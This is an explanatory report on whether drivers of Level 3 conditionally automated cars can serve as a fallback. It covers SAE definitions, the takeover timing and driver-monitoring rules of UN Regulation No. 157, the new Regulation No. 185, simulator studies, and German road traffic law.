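# The fallback-ready driver: takeover performance in conditionally automated cars

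## What a fallback-ready driver is and how a handover runs

In conditional automation, the car does all the driving within set conditions, and the person at the wheel may look away from the road. When the car reaches something it cannot handle, it gives a signal, and the person must start driving again. Engineers call that person "fallback-ready", and the arrangement depends on their being able to respond. Few cars have offered conditional automation, and two German pioneers are retreating from it. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is dropping it from this year's 7 Series facelift and that Mercedes-Benz is expected to do the same with the S-Class and EQS.

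### Who does what at Levels 2, 3 and 4

The vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document by the engineering association SAE International that is better known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Only the middle levels matter for the handover.

At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver watches the road throughout and corrects the system when it errs. J3016 calls this "partial driving automation" and uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, where the system either steers or controls the speed, but not both. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers the approval of Level 2 cars, uses "assistance" more broadly and calls their systems "Driver Control Assistance Systems". It keeps the driver responsible at all times and allows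 drivers to disengage from driving only at Level 3 and above.

At Level 3, conditional automation, the system also monitors the road. Within its operating conditions (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic it was designed for), it handles everything, including sudden emergencies, so nobody expects the driver to spot a pedestrian that the sensors have missed. The driver has to take over when the operating conditions end or something breaks. At Level 4 the system handles those situations too, if necessary by bringing the car to a safe stop. The person in the driver's seat is then a passenger and may ignore any prompt to drive. China's mandatory safety standard, due to take effect in July 2027, makes the same distinction between cars that need a ready driver and cars that don't, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

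SAE International defines the fallback-ready user as the user of a vehicle with an engaged Level 3 system who is "properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle" and receptive both to the system's requests to intervene and to vehicle failures so evident that they compel a response. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats this wording as the current consensus.

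A fallback-ready driver must be receptive, which demands less than being watchful. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring without having been monitoring it. The driver can therefore read a book and need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror, but has to notice a tyre bursting, because the car pulls hard to one side. According to the carmakers' account, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, a mechanical failure may in rare cases require the driver to take over without any request from the system.

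A definition of this kind assigns a job without establishing whether people do it. In SAE International's J3016, a person's "role" is the one the design expects them to have, so a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver while neglecting it. Level 3 likewise assumes that a fallback-ready user is there. Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023), in *A human factors perspective*, object that the SAE terminology leaves out what a person needs to make the transition safely. That is a fair complaint against anyone who uses the definition as evidence. A driver can hear the takeover signal at once and still not know what the traffic is doing. ISO (2020) treats the driver's state of mind more carefully than SAE does, with separate headings for receptivity, attentiveness, situation awareness and mind wandering.

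### One handover on a motorway

Suppose a driver is reading a paperback at 110 km/h while the system she has switched on keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the lorry ahead. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), under which carmakers obtain approval for such systems, allows this at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The car keeps checking that she is in her seat and able to respond.

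Cones close the driver's lane some way ahead. The sensors detect the roadworks, and the system, which cannot drive through them, issues a takeover request. According to Inagaki (2018), in *レベル 3 の自動運転* ("Automated driving at Level 3"), SAE International called this signal a "take-over request" until 2016 and has since called it a "request to intervene". The UN term is "transition demand". The driver gets a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. If she had been watching a film on the car's own display, the system would have stopped it at the same moment, but she is reading a paperback and has to put it down herself.

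She looks up at the road, puts her hands on the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. She checks where the cones begin, how hard the lorry is braking and whether the next lane has a gap. She is building situation awareness, which means perceiving the surrounding traffic, understanding it and anticipating what it will do next. These steps overlap, and her hands may be on the wheel well before she understands the traffic. Then she brakes or steers, the system switches off, and she drives past the cones, perhaps a little unevenly at first, until her driving is steady again.

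The car has to keep driving until the driver takes over. Inagaki explains that under the 2016 edition of J3016, the system in principle stopped working a certain time after its request, so a driver who missed the signal, or heard it but hesitated, could be left in a car that nobody controlled. UN Regulation No. 157 prevents this by requiring the system to keep running until the driver takes over or the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it automatically slows and stops. Except in severe failures, the manoeuvre may start no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

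Researchers lay three measures over this sequence:

| Measure | What it covers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | From the takeover request to the system's limit or the hazard | From the signal to the cones |
| Takeover time | From the takeover request to the first deliberate steering or pedal input | From the signal to her first braking or steering |
| Takeover quality | How safely and steadily the person drives after resuming control | Her passage past the cones |

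If the takeover request comes eight seconds before the car would reach the cones and the driver brakes after three, she has five seconds left, or about 150 metres at an unchanged 110 km/h. The figures are invented, but they show why a takeover time means little without the time budget, here eight seconds.

Takeover time is also hard to define. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found researchers using the same terms for different intervals. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel, or until the driver presses a button for manual driving. Others, including the reviewers, measure until the first conscious input, which studies usually take to be a steering-wheel angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10 per cent. Two of the studies in the review found that drivers get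 their hands and feet ready in much the same time whatever the situation, possibly because the movement is close to a reflex. Measuring only to that point therefore reveals little about whether the driver has worked out what to do. The first conscious input is a better measure, but it is still only a proxy for that understanding, since a startled driver can turn the wheel by 2 degrees without having looked in a mirror.

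The driver's first input does not always coincide with the moment the system gives up control. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the driver can end automated control with a switch, by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. During a takeover request, she can also end it by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that she is attentive, for instance that she is looking mainly at the road ahead. She is then in control before she has made any input that a researcher would count.

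### Exits, surprises and breakdowns

UN Regulation No. 157 classifies handovers by whether the system has information about the event in advance, for example when the driver switches the system on. The roadworks in this example are an "unplanned event" because the system had no such information, even if the driver has been passing the warning signs for weeks.

The standard example of a planned event is a motorway exit on the route. The car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop by itself before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. The exit is on the map, so designers can give the driver plenty of time.

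Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance and a load falling off a truck. The system has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, so the driver's time budget depends on how far ahead the system can detect it. At 130 km/h a car covers 36 metres a second, so every extra second of warning requires detection 36 metres further up the road, unless the car slows down. Some of these events develop gradually. In an example from SAE International, a system uses its map and the vehicle in front to get through a short stretch of faded lane lines, and calls the driver only if the lines stay hidden for longer. If a collision is imminent, the Regulation requires the car itself to brake or swerve.

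Failures complicate a handover because the part that fails may be one the system needs to keep driving until the driver takes over. When a radar sensor fails in one of SAE International's examples, the system requests a takeover and keeps driving for several seconds while slowing down. Under UN Regulation No. 157, any failure that stops the system from meeting the requirements triggers an immediate request, and after a severe one the car may begin its minimum risk manoeuvre at once. SAE International and the Regulation treat a burst tyre differently. SAE International expects the fallback-ready user to feel the car pull and steer it to the hard shoulder, with or without a request. The Regulation counts a sudden loss of tyre pressure as a severe vehicle failure, so the car may already be stopping before the driver understands what has happened.

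Results from one kind of handover do not apply to another. A driver who copes well with an exit announced far in advance may not cope well with a sensor failure.

### How researchers stage a takeover

Much of the evidence comes from driving simulators. A participant sits in a mock-up of a car, or sometimes a complete car, facing a projected road. After the participant has practised, the automation drives while the participant reads, talks on the phone or watches a video, which researchers call the non-driving task. The takeover request sounds at a moment the experimenter chooses, often because a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and the time budget starts.

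The simulator logs steering, pedals and the car's position many times a second, and a camera may track the driver's eyes. Researchers calculate the takeover time from these records. They judge takeover quality by how sharply the driver braked or swerved, how close the car came to others, how far it strayed in its lane and whether it crashed. Some also record bodily signs of stress or ask participants how the takeover felt.

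Researchers vary the conditions from one run to the next. In a study by Körber and colleagues that Liang and colleagues tabulate, younger and older drivers took over either during a phone conversation or with no other task, in light, medium or dense traffic, twelve combinations in all. Dense traffic meant at least 20 vehicles per kilometre of lane. Another study, by Yoon and colleagues, tested light, sound and vibration as takeover signals, alone and in every combination, both during a phone conversation and during a video.

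Takeovers also vary in urgency. The reviewers count a takeover as highly urgent if a collision is eight seconds away or less, or if the experimenters told participants to react as fast as they could. Urgency is low if a collision is fifteen seconds away or more, or if none is expected. Of the 28 cases in their table of examples, 26 are highly urgent. The table samples only three studies and may not represent the field, but it shows why readers should check the urgency before comparing two takeover times.

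A simulator lets researchers stage a near-crash safely and repeat it exactly for each participant. But participants know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to happen, and a mistake cannot injure them. Liang and colleagues caution that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. On a test track, the car and its motion are real, though the experimenter still decides when the takeover request comes. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has published three experiments with prototype cars on closed tracks in mixed traffic. The first examined which features of a takeover request work best at Level 2.

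### When a fallback is real

J3016 defines the driver as the fallback, but whether she can actually serve as one is an open question, which evidence can answer if it is split into three parts. The first is whether she is available when the car requests a takeover, meaning in her seat, awake and able to notice the signal. The second is whether she takes over within the time budget, with enough time left to be useful. The budget has to be long enough for slow drivers as well as the average driver. The third is whether she leaves the car safer than the alternative would have.

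The last part is easy to forget because it requires comparing the driver with what the car would do if she didn't respond. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the car would perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. It would turn on its hazard lights and slow to a standstill, in its own lane or, if it could change lanes safely, somewhere better such as the hard shoulder. A stationary car in a live motorway lane is dangerous, so a moderately clumsy driver may still be the better option. A driver who responds within two seconds but swerves into an occupied lane is not the better option, even though she was available and quick. The conditions that Liang and colleagues tabulate compare drivers with other drivers, such as old with young or busy with idle. To test the third part, an experiment also needs a condition in which nobody responds and the car stops by itself.

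## What UN Regulation No. 157 requires of the car and the driver

Where it applies, UN Regulation No. 157 legally sets how long a car waits for its driver to take over and what it does if nobody responds. The Regulation sets conditions for type approval, in which a national authority certifies a vehicle model before sale and other participating countries accept the certificate. It binds carmakers and places no duty on the driver. A driver who falls asleep may break her country's traffic law, but the Regulation only requires the car to detect the situation and respond to it.

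### From traffic jams to 130 km/h

Although the system does all the driving, the Regulation calls it an "Automated Lane Keeping System". The name suited the original United Nations text fairly well, since that version did not allow the car to cross a lane marking. It also covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, which on a motorway limited the system to traffic jams.

The 01 series of amendments, which took effect on 4 January 2023, raised the system's maximum speed to 130 km/h, extended the regulation to vans, lorries and buses, and allowed the system to change lanes. Above 60 km/h, the vehicle must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre so that it can leave a fast lane before it stops. Only cars and vans may also change lanes in ordinary driving, for instance to overtake. The required forward sensor range rises with the system's top speed, from at least 46 metres for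 60 km/h to at least 150 metres for 130 km/h.

Cars approved under the original text and cars approved under the 01 series can be on the road at once. Countries may still grant approvals under the original text, but other countries do not have to accept those first issued after 1 September 2023, and must accept older ones only until 1 September 2027. The UN also issues supplements, which amend a series without renumbering it, as it did for the original text in September 2021. Supplements may also have changed details of the 01 series since it was published in March 2023.

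### The clock of a takeover request

The following sequence, timed from the car's takeover request, applies if the driver never responds and nothing has seriously failed.

| Time after the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and stops films and other entertainment on its own displays. The system keeps driving. |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning escalates and stays escalated. Unless the car is stationary, it must now include something the driver can feel. |
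| 10 s at the earliest | The minimum risk manoeuvre begins. The hazard lights come on, the warning changes again, and the car slows down, aiming to brake at no more than 4 m/s². |
| Standstill | The system switches off. The hazard lights stay on, and the car does not move again until someone drives it. |

Before the manoeuvre begins, the system may reduce speed to stay safe, but it may not stop the car unless the situation requires it, for example because a vehicle is blocking the way. The only other exception is when the system brakes briefly to alert the driver, which it is allowed to do and which may bring the car to a halt below 20 km/h.

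The limit of 4 m/s² means firm braking, well short of an emergency stop. A car braking steadily at that rate from 110 km/h needs nearly eight seconds to stop. If the driver with the paperback never looked up, her car would therefore stop about 18 seconds after the request at the earliest, having travelled more than 400 metres. If the car has to change lanes to reach the hard shoulder, it normally waits until three seconds after the start of the manoeuvre. The driver can still take over at any point before the car stops. If she does not, she has to restart the car before she can use the system again.

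The ten seconds set how soon after the request the minimum risk manoeuvre may begin. They do not guarantee the driver ten seconds' warning before a hazard. In the roadworks example, the driver had eight seconds between the signal and the cones, which is compatible with the Regulation. A general clause of the Regulation requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition but gives no figure. For an unplanned event, the car must issue the request upon detection, which may come late. At 130 km/h, a car covers the minimum sensor range of 150 metres in about four seconds if it does not slow down.

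The minimum risk manoeuvre can begin no earlier than ten seconds after the takeover request, but a car eight seconds from the cones would, at unchanged speed, hit them two seconds before that. Other provisions have to prevent that crash. The system must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates, even during a takeover request. If braking at up to 5 m/s² can no longer avoid a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving where appropriate. During the first ten seconds, the car must therefore still avoid collisions, while the driver's task is to take over the driving.

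The Regulation sets no latest start for the manoeuvre, so a carmaker may design the system to wait longer than ten seconds before it begins to stop the car.

Before a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can still stop in time if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, this means at least 19 seconds ahead, with ten seconds for the wait and nine for braking at the full 4 m/s². Gentler braking would require an earlier request. Planned handovers are the only ones for which the rules imply a minimum time budget, and they are also the easiest for the driver.

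After a severe failure, such as the loss of power, brakes or an essential component like an electronic control unit, the minimum risk manoeuvre may begin at once and may involve harder braking. A system in this state may no longer meet the Regulation's other requirements, so it is required only to aim for a safe handover. The failure of one sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation; otherwise the driver still has ten seconds to take over. Carmakers must declare in advance which failures trigger an immediate manoeuvre.

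The Regulation contains figures for human reactions, which set a standard for the car's emergency reactions. An annex describes a "competent and careful" driver, against whom the authorities can judge which collisions the system ought to avoid. In one of its two models, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess a risk, starts braking 0.75 seconds later and needs another 0.6 seconds to brake fully. These figures describe an attentive person who is already watching the road, so they are not estimates of how fast someone can put down a book and drive.

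### What the car has to check while the driver looks away

The car must monitor whether the driver is available, starting with whether the driver is seated and belted. The system switches on only if the driver is seated, belted and available. Once it is on, the car must request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than one second.

Availability is harder to establish, and the regulation bases it on signs of activity. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate criteria have each confirmed her availability within the last 30 seconds. Examples of these criteria are use of a control that only the driver can operate, blinking, eye closure, and a conscious movement of the head or body. A driver absorbed in a film can meet the requirement by blinking and shifting in her seat. None of the examples requires her to look at the road,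 which is consistent with conditional automation. Whether drivers who show these signs are ready to drive is an empirical question.

The car must warn the driver immediately if it classes her as unavailable or can no longer monitor two availability criteria, for instance because something is blocking the camera. The warning may last up to 15 seconds. If she has not reacted by then, the car must issue a takeover request, which starts the countdown described above.

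Suppose that a driver faints immediately after the car has registered a blink and a head movement. On the loosest settings the Regulation allows, 30 seconds pass before the car has to class her as unavailable, 15 more before it has to request a takeover, and at least another ten before the minimum risk manoeuvre may begin. The car therefore travels for at least 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, with no driver able to take over. This need not cause a crash, since the system is still driving and still has to avoid collisions. A carmaker can also make the delay much shorter, because the system may class the driver as unavailable at any time, for example when a camera detects that her eyes are closed.

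When the car issues a takeover request, it must stop any film playing on its own displays. The rule does not cover a phone, a laptop or a newspaper, and the time the driver spends putting one away counts towards the ten seconds allowed for taking over.

The car must control the wipers, lights and demister as needed so that the driver can see well enough to resume driving at any time. During a takeover request, it displays a picture of hands on a steering wheel to show the driver what to do.

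### How the system gives up control

Attentiveness is checked separately from availability, and a driver can be available for long periods without being attentive. The check becomes relevant when the driver starts to take over. A driver counts as attentive if the car confirms that she is looking mainly at the road ahead, that she is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or that her head movements are mainly directed towards the driving task.

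The attentiveness check applies when the driver takes over by grasping the wheel during a takeover request, but not to all other methods. If she steers against the system, the force and duration needed to override it must depend partly on the attentiveness criteria, presumably so that a distracted driver who knocks the wheel does not take control by accident. If she uses the off switch, the regulation requires protection against accidental use, such as requiring a double press, and some assurance that she is holding the wheel. It sets no condition on where she is looking, either then or when she brakes or accelerates with a hand on the wheel. A driver who responds to the alarm by grabbing the wheel and braking hard has therefore taken over, whether or not she has seen what is ahead.

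Using the pedals alone does not end automated control. If the driver brakes without holding the steering wheel, the car slows down as she wishes and issues a takeover request, but the system keeps steering. Using the indicator also triggers a request. If the driver's steering or braking is about to cause a collision, the car may reduce or suppress that input. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed.

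When the system switches off, it must not automatically fall back to driver assistance that keeps steering or holding the speed. This ban on switching to Level 2 avoids a familiar confusion, in which the driver does not know how much the car is still doing, but it also means that she must steer and control the speed from the first second. The regulation allows a steering aid to fade out gradually while she gets used to holding the lane again, and it requires safety systems such as automatic emergency braking to stay on.

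### What the recorder stores

Every approved car must have a recorder that logs interactions between the system and the driver, and the system cannot be active unless the recorder works. The recorder logs when the system switches on and off, and whether the driver ended automated control with the switch, the steering, the brake or the accelerator. For each takeover request, it stores the reason: a planned or unplanned event, a failure, an unavailable driver, an empty driver's seat or unfastened seat belt, or the driver's use of the pedals or indicator. It also records emergency and minimum risk manoeuvres, severe failures, detected collisions and any suppression of the driver's inputs.

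The recorder lets an investigator establish after a crash whether the car or the driver was in control, which is its main purpose. It is less useful for studying takeovers. Each entry needs only a label, a reason, a date and a time, with the software version identifiable. The time need only be accurate to within one second either way, which is coarse for an interval that may last three or four seconds. The required entries do not include where the driver was looking or how she steered afterwards, so they cannot be used to measure takeover quality. They also omit the warning that an unavailable driver gets before a takeover request, so the mandatory log would not show that a driver had repeatedly nodded off and stirred at each warning.

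When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. When the 01 series appeared, the UN working party on automated vehicles was considering a capacity of 2,500 timestamps, which it estimated would cover six months of use. The data must survive a severe impact. If the car also has an event data recorder, which stores technical data around a crash, investigators can read the last 30 seconds of entries alongside the recorder's data. National and regional laws govern who may see the entries.

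### What the carmaker has to prove

Approval requires an audit (Annex 4 of the Regulation), tests on a track (Annex 5) and tests on public roads (Annex 6). The carmaker must demonstrate, in the audit and the relevant tests, compliance with the rules on takeover requests, driver monitoring and warnings. The audit matters most for conditions that the tests do not reproduce.

For the audit, the carmaker must list the types of situation that lead to a takeover request, explain how the car recognises an available driver, and analyse what could go wrong, including foreseeable misuse and misunderstandings by the driver. The authority examines the reasoning, carries out spot checks, and judges whether the system creates more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual car. After approval, the carmaker remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

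Many of the Regulation's apparently firm numbers leave something for the carmaker to decide and justify:

| Matter | What the Regulation fixes | What the carmaker decides and justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | "Sufficient time"; a request upon detection of an unplanned event | How much time is sufficient, and how far ahead the car detects trouble beyond the minimum range |
| Waiting for the driver | At least 10 s, except after severe failures | Whether to wait longer |
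| Availability | Two criteria within 30 s; a warning of up to 15 s | Which criteria to combine, and how strictly to apply them |
| Attentiveness | Gaze at the road, gaze at the mirrors or suitable head movement | How the car confirms it, or an equally safe alternative |
| Severe failures | The manoeuvre may begin at once | Which failures qualify |

For this report, the regulation's main weakness is in the evidence it requires about drivers. Its audit annex lists "testing with real end users" as one example of suitable validation, along with computer-based tests of components and road trials. The annex does not make such testing compulsory, and it sets no number of participants, range of ages or share of drivers who must take over in time. A test driver on a track can confirm that the warning escalates after four seconds, but finding out how an ordinary owner responds after forty minutes of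 television requires a different experiment. Some carmakers may well have run one. However, the detailed analyses can stay confidential. The carmaker keeps them and lets the approval authority inspect them, so outsiders cannot assume that they will see the results.

Approval under Regulation No. 157 therefore shows that the car warns the driver, waits for a response and stops according to the rules, and that an authority has accepted the carmaker's case that it meets the remaining requirements. It is weaker evidence of what drivers do while the car waits.

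### The new Regulation No. 185

According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article on a vendor's website, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted broader common rules on 24 June 2026 that will cover automated driving systems in general. The rules have two parallel versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval under a 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States.

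No. 185 was still a draft after the vote, according to a United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July 2026, which gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027. This fits the January target in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

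The new package of global rules still provides for a standby driver, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents it as the first global regulation of "fully autonomous" driving. AUTOCRYPT distinguishes two classes of feature in the rules. An "ADSF-1" feature needs a fallback user who resumes control on request, as in conditional automation, while an "ADSF-2" feature does not. No. 157 has no equivalent of ADSF-2, since every system it covers must monitor the driver and be able to request a takeover. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the new Regulation also covers light four-wheeled vehicles.

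AUTOCRYPT reports that, for an ADSF-1 feature, the system must verify the fallback user's readiness before it transfers control. Under one provision in the drafting papers, this could involve checking whether the user is looking at the part of the surroundings that matters for driving. An April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would divide that area into zones in the accompanying guidance: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the situation, the system might need to see the user look at just one zone or at several.

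The working proposals raise the possibility of requiring several glances. This would improve on No. 157, which requires only one confirmed sign of attentiveness, because a driver about to change lanes needs to check the mirror as well as the road ahead. Counting glances at the instrument display is more doubtful, because the takeover instruction may well appear there and a driver can read it without learning anything about the traffic. Much will depend on the final guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled for the working party's session of 14 to 18 September 2026.

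The larger change is in how carmakers must show that a system is safe. The co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the World Forum in March that they rely more on the carmaker's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and lists the management of transitions between automated and manual driving among the technical requirements.

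No. 157 already relies on the carmaker's evidence to establish what counts as "sufficient time" for a handover, and a regulation built around the safety case is likely to rely on that evidence more. This could help if authorities insist on trials with ordinary drivers and data from cars in use. It could also make handovers harder to compare between models, because a fixed sequence of four and ten seconds, though crude, applies to every carmaker.

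For now, No. 185 does not replace No. 157. The United Nations notification covers only the new Regulation and withdraws no existing approval, and the 01 series has its own transitional dates. A motorway system with a fallback-ready driver appears to fit the subject matter of both, so the two may coexist for some time. The new text will probably change, as the drafting group has already requested a mandate to prepare amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the working party in January that her country was basing its national regulation on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions.

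## The case that a driver on standby is a workable fallback

Supporters of conditional automation argue that a well-designed car rarely needs its driver to take over quickly. The fullest official account of this argument is the German federal government's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), a report to parliament on Germany's automated driving law. Germany and Japan had led the drafting of UN Regulation No. 157, so the government could also explain what the drafters intended.

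*Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) presents the carmakers' side. It is a set of guidelines from L3Pilot, an EU-funded project that tested automated cars with more than 750 users in seven countries. Most of its writers worked for carmakers or suppliers, including BMW and Mercedes-Benz, which both later won approval for Level 3 cars.

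### Five premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The system recognises its own limits in time to call the driver.
2. It keeps driving while she returns to the task, and it handles any emergency that is too sudden to hand over.
3. The car monitors whether she is available.
4. Most handovers are foreseeable, so the warning can be generous.
5. If she does not respond, the car stops by itself.

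If all five hold, the driver only has to respond within a time that most people can manage, and the car stops itself if the driver doesn't.

The driver is a fallback only in a narrow sense, because the car must still handle sudden emergencies. The German government expects the car to handle them better than a person would, because it can react faster. The hardest example the government gives is a slower car cutting in just ahead. If the car handles such emergencies, the driver doesn't have to, which would answer the common objection to Level 3 that nobody can look up from a book and avoid a crash two seconds later.

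The driver's remaining task is to take over when given ample warning, and the government cites research that found this manageable. In a simulator study by Damböck and colleagues (2012), drivers with eight seconds' warning performed on average about as well as in manual driving, though some still made mistakes and the researchers advised adding a safety margin. The government also addresses the worry that drivers on standby will fall asleep. In a simulator study by Schömig and colleagues (2015), tiredness rose clearly in drivers who had nothing to do, but not in those who had an engaging task. If that holds on the road, drivers who are allowed to read may be better able to take over than drivers who have to watch the motorway.

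The premise that handovers are foreseeable is plausible for a car heading for a known exit. How often roadworks or heavy rain force an earlier handover depends on the road and the season. The government itself expects takeover requests to be frequent at Level 3, since the system will keep reaching its limits. Frequent requests would give drivers practice, but also more chances to get a handover wrong.

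Both governments and carmakers treat the driver as the first fallback and the automatic stop, or minimum risk manoeuvre, as the second. Cao and colleagues write that the manoeuvre "could be very simple" if the driver can take over at any time, though they still recommend having one because of product liability. The Regulation makes the manoeuvre compulsory, and the German government describes it as an additional safety net for cases where the driver is responsible for failing to take over.

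That safety net helps only when the driver does nothing. The argument therefore holds only if drivers who do respond mostly drive acceptably, a condition missing from the list.

### The driver compared with a stopped car

Supporters of keeping a driver on standby argue that a car that can stop by itself still can't always resolve the situation that made it stop. A car that cannot interpret a set of cones may halt in front of them and block the traffic behind it. A person can see that the lane shifts to the left, let a lorry pass and drive on. A person can also make room for an ambulance or keep driving when snow hides the lane markings.

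Cao and colleagues give a technical reason to prefer the driver. The minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car stops itself, becomes relevant only once the function has reached its limits, so the car will probably lack some of the information it normally has. They advise designers to compare what the sensors still deliver then with what the manoeuvre requires, and to close the gap, for instance with redundant equipment. A driver with a clear windscreen can still see the road as well as before.

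This is a good argument for having a driver on standby, but only in situations she has had time to understand. It also weakens the premise that stopping the car is enough in every other situation, because the more hazardous a stopped car is, the more it matters that somebody responds.

### The driver compared with an ordinary driver

Supporters also argue that a standby driver should be compared with ordinary drivers rather than a perfect one. People who drive by hand get tired, look at their phones and miss things, and at those moments at most a driver assistance system is steering the car. In a Level 3 car, drivers are inattentive while the system is driving. A fair test would cover the whole journey, counting both the crashes that happen and those the automation prevents.

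The comparison can be written down. Let *m* be the number of crashes per kilometre in manual driving and *s* the number while the system drives. If the driver has to take over *h* times per kilometre, and each handover adds *p* crashes on average, conditional automation is safer when

*s* + *hp* < *m*, or *p* < (*m* − *s*)/*h*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that manual driving produces one crash per million kilometres, that the system halves this, and that a handover occurs every 50 kilometres. Handovers could then cause no more than one crash per 40,000 before they cancelled out the system's safety benefit. A simulator study with sixty participants cannot measure a risk that small. Supporters can fairly reply that simulator studies stage difficult handovers, whereas most real ones would be routine, which would lower the average risk. Even so, they need to show much more than that most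 people manage the handover.

The German government bases its case for the safety benefits on research commissioned by BASt, the federal highway research institute. The researchers used traffic simulations to estimate how many crashes automated systems could potentially prevent. If every car had a system for motorway traffic jams, it could prevent 8 per cent of all motorway crashes. More capable systems for motorways and other roads could prevent up to half of all crashes outside towns if every car had one, or between 13 and 17 per cent if a quarter of cars did. The study mixes Level 3 with Level 4 systems, however, so these larger figures provide little evidence for relying on a standby driver.

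The average motorist is a lower standard than the "competent and careful" driver against whom authorities judge a car under the Regulation, because the average includes people who drive drunk or exhausted. An argument that starts by comparing the car with distracted motorists must use that comparison throughout.

### What industry and governments asked for

The trade bodies OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers worldwide, and CLEPA, which represents European suppliers, took a large part in the negotiations. Together or separately, they submitted about a quarter of the 70 papers that the United Nations register lists for 2019. Several concerned the driver's side of the handover, such as how the system should react to different driver inputs and what should happen when the driver herself triggers a takeover request. Early in 2020, according to that year's register, they commented on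 proposed braking limits, and OICA analysed the requirements for changing lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

Much of the bargaining between governments was about the terms on which a driver would stand by. Germany submitted a consolidated draft in January 2019, and Japan added requirements with justifications that November. The Korean testing institute KATRI proposed criteria for verifying that the driver is available, and the Netherlands wanted a clearer definition of a severe failure.

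The governments adopted the Regulation in June 2020 for traffic jams only, where the case for a standby driver is easiest to make. Nearby traffic is slow, and one more stationary car is a modest danger. By September, before the Regulation had entered into force, Germany had proposed the higher speeds and lane changes that the 01 series later allowed. It argued that drivers could then use such systems for more of their time on motorways, which would increase the safety benefit. OICA and CLEPA also proposed amendments, including an extension to commercial vehicles and buses.

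The move to higher speeds made the driver's role more important. Road and test-track trials cited by the German government suggested that people take longer to resume control in flowing traffic than in stop-and-go traffic. Letting the car change lanes before it stops does not help a driver who takes over quickly but misjudges a gap at 130 km/h.

Industry recognises that drivers differ. GlobalAutoRegs records that OICA made a submission during the drafting of the newer global rules on how drivers vary in responding to takeover requests and what this implies for handover requirements.

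### How German law puts the view into practice

Until 2017, it was doubtful whether a driver in Germany could legally read a book at the wheel, however good the car was. A 2018 paper by the research service of the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, describes Level 3 driving before then as inadmissible or at least problematic. Sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act changed this on 21 June 2017.

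*Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a more recent paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, summarises the conditions that Section 1a sets for the car. The system must be able to steer and control the speed, obey traffic rules, and let the driver override it at any time. It must also recognise when she has to drive, tell her with enough time to spare, and alert her if she uses it in a way that contradicts the manufacturer's description. These conditions closely match the first two premises of the argument. Under the section's wording in Haufe's *§§ 1*, a legal publisher's text of the Act, a person who switches the system on and uses it to control the car is still legally its driver, even though she is not steering.

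Section 1b allows the driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but she must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, literally "ready to perceive", which is close to SAE International's "receptive". She must resume control promptly when the system issues a takeover request, or when she recognises, or obvious circumstances should make her recognise, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold. For example, a system meant for motorways should not be used on a country road.

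"Promptly" translates *unverzüglich*, which German lawyers read as "without culpable delay". The German government says this must be judged case by case. The Act therefore sets no time limit in seconds, and a driver who is slow through no fault of her own has not broken it. Because a blameless delay can still end in a collision, compliance with section 1b is poor evidence that the fallback has worked.

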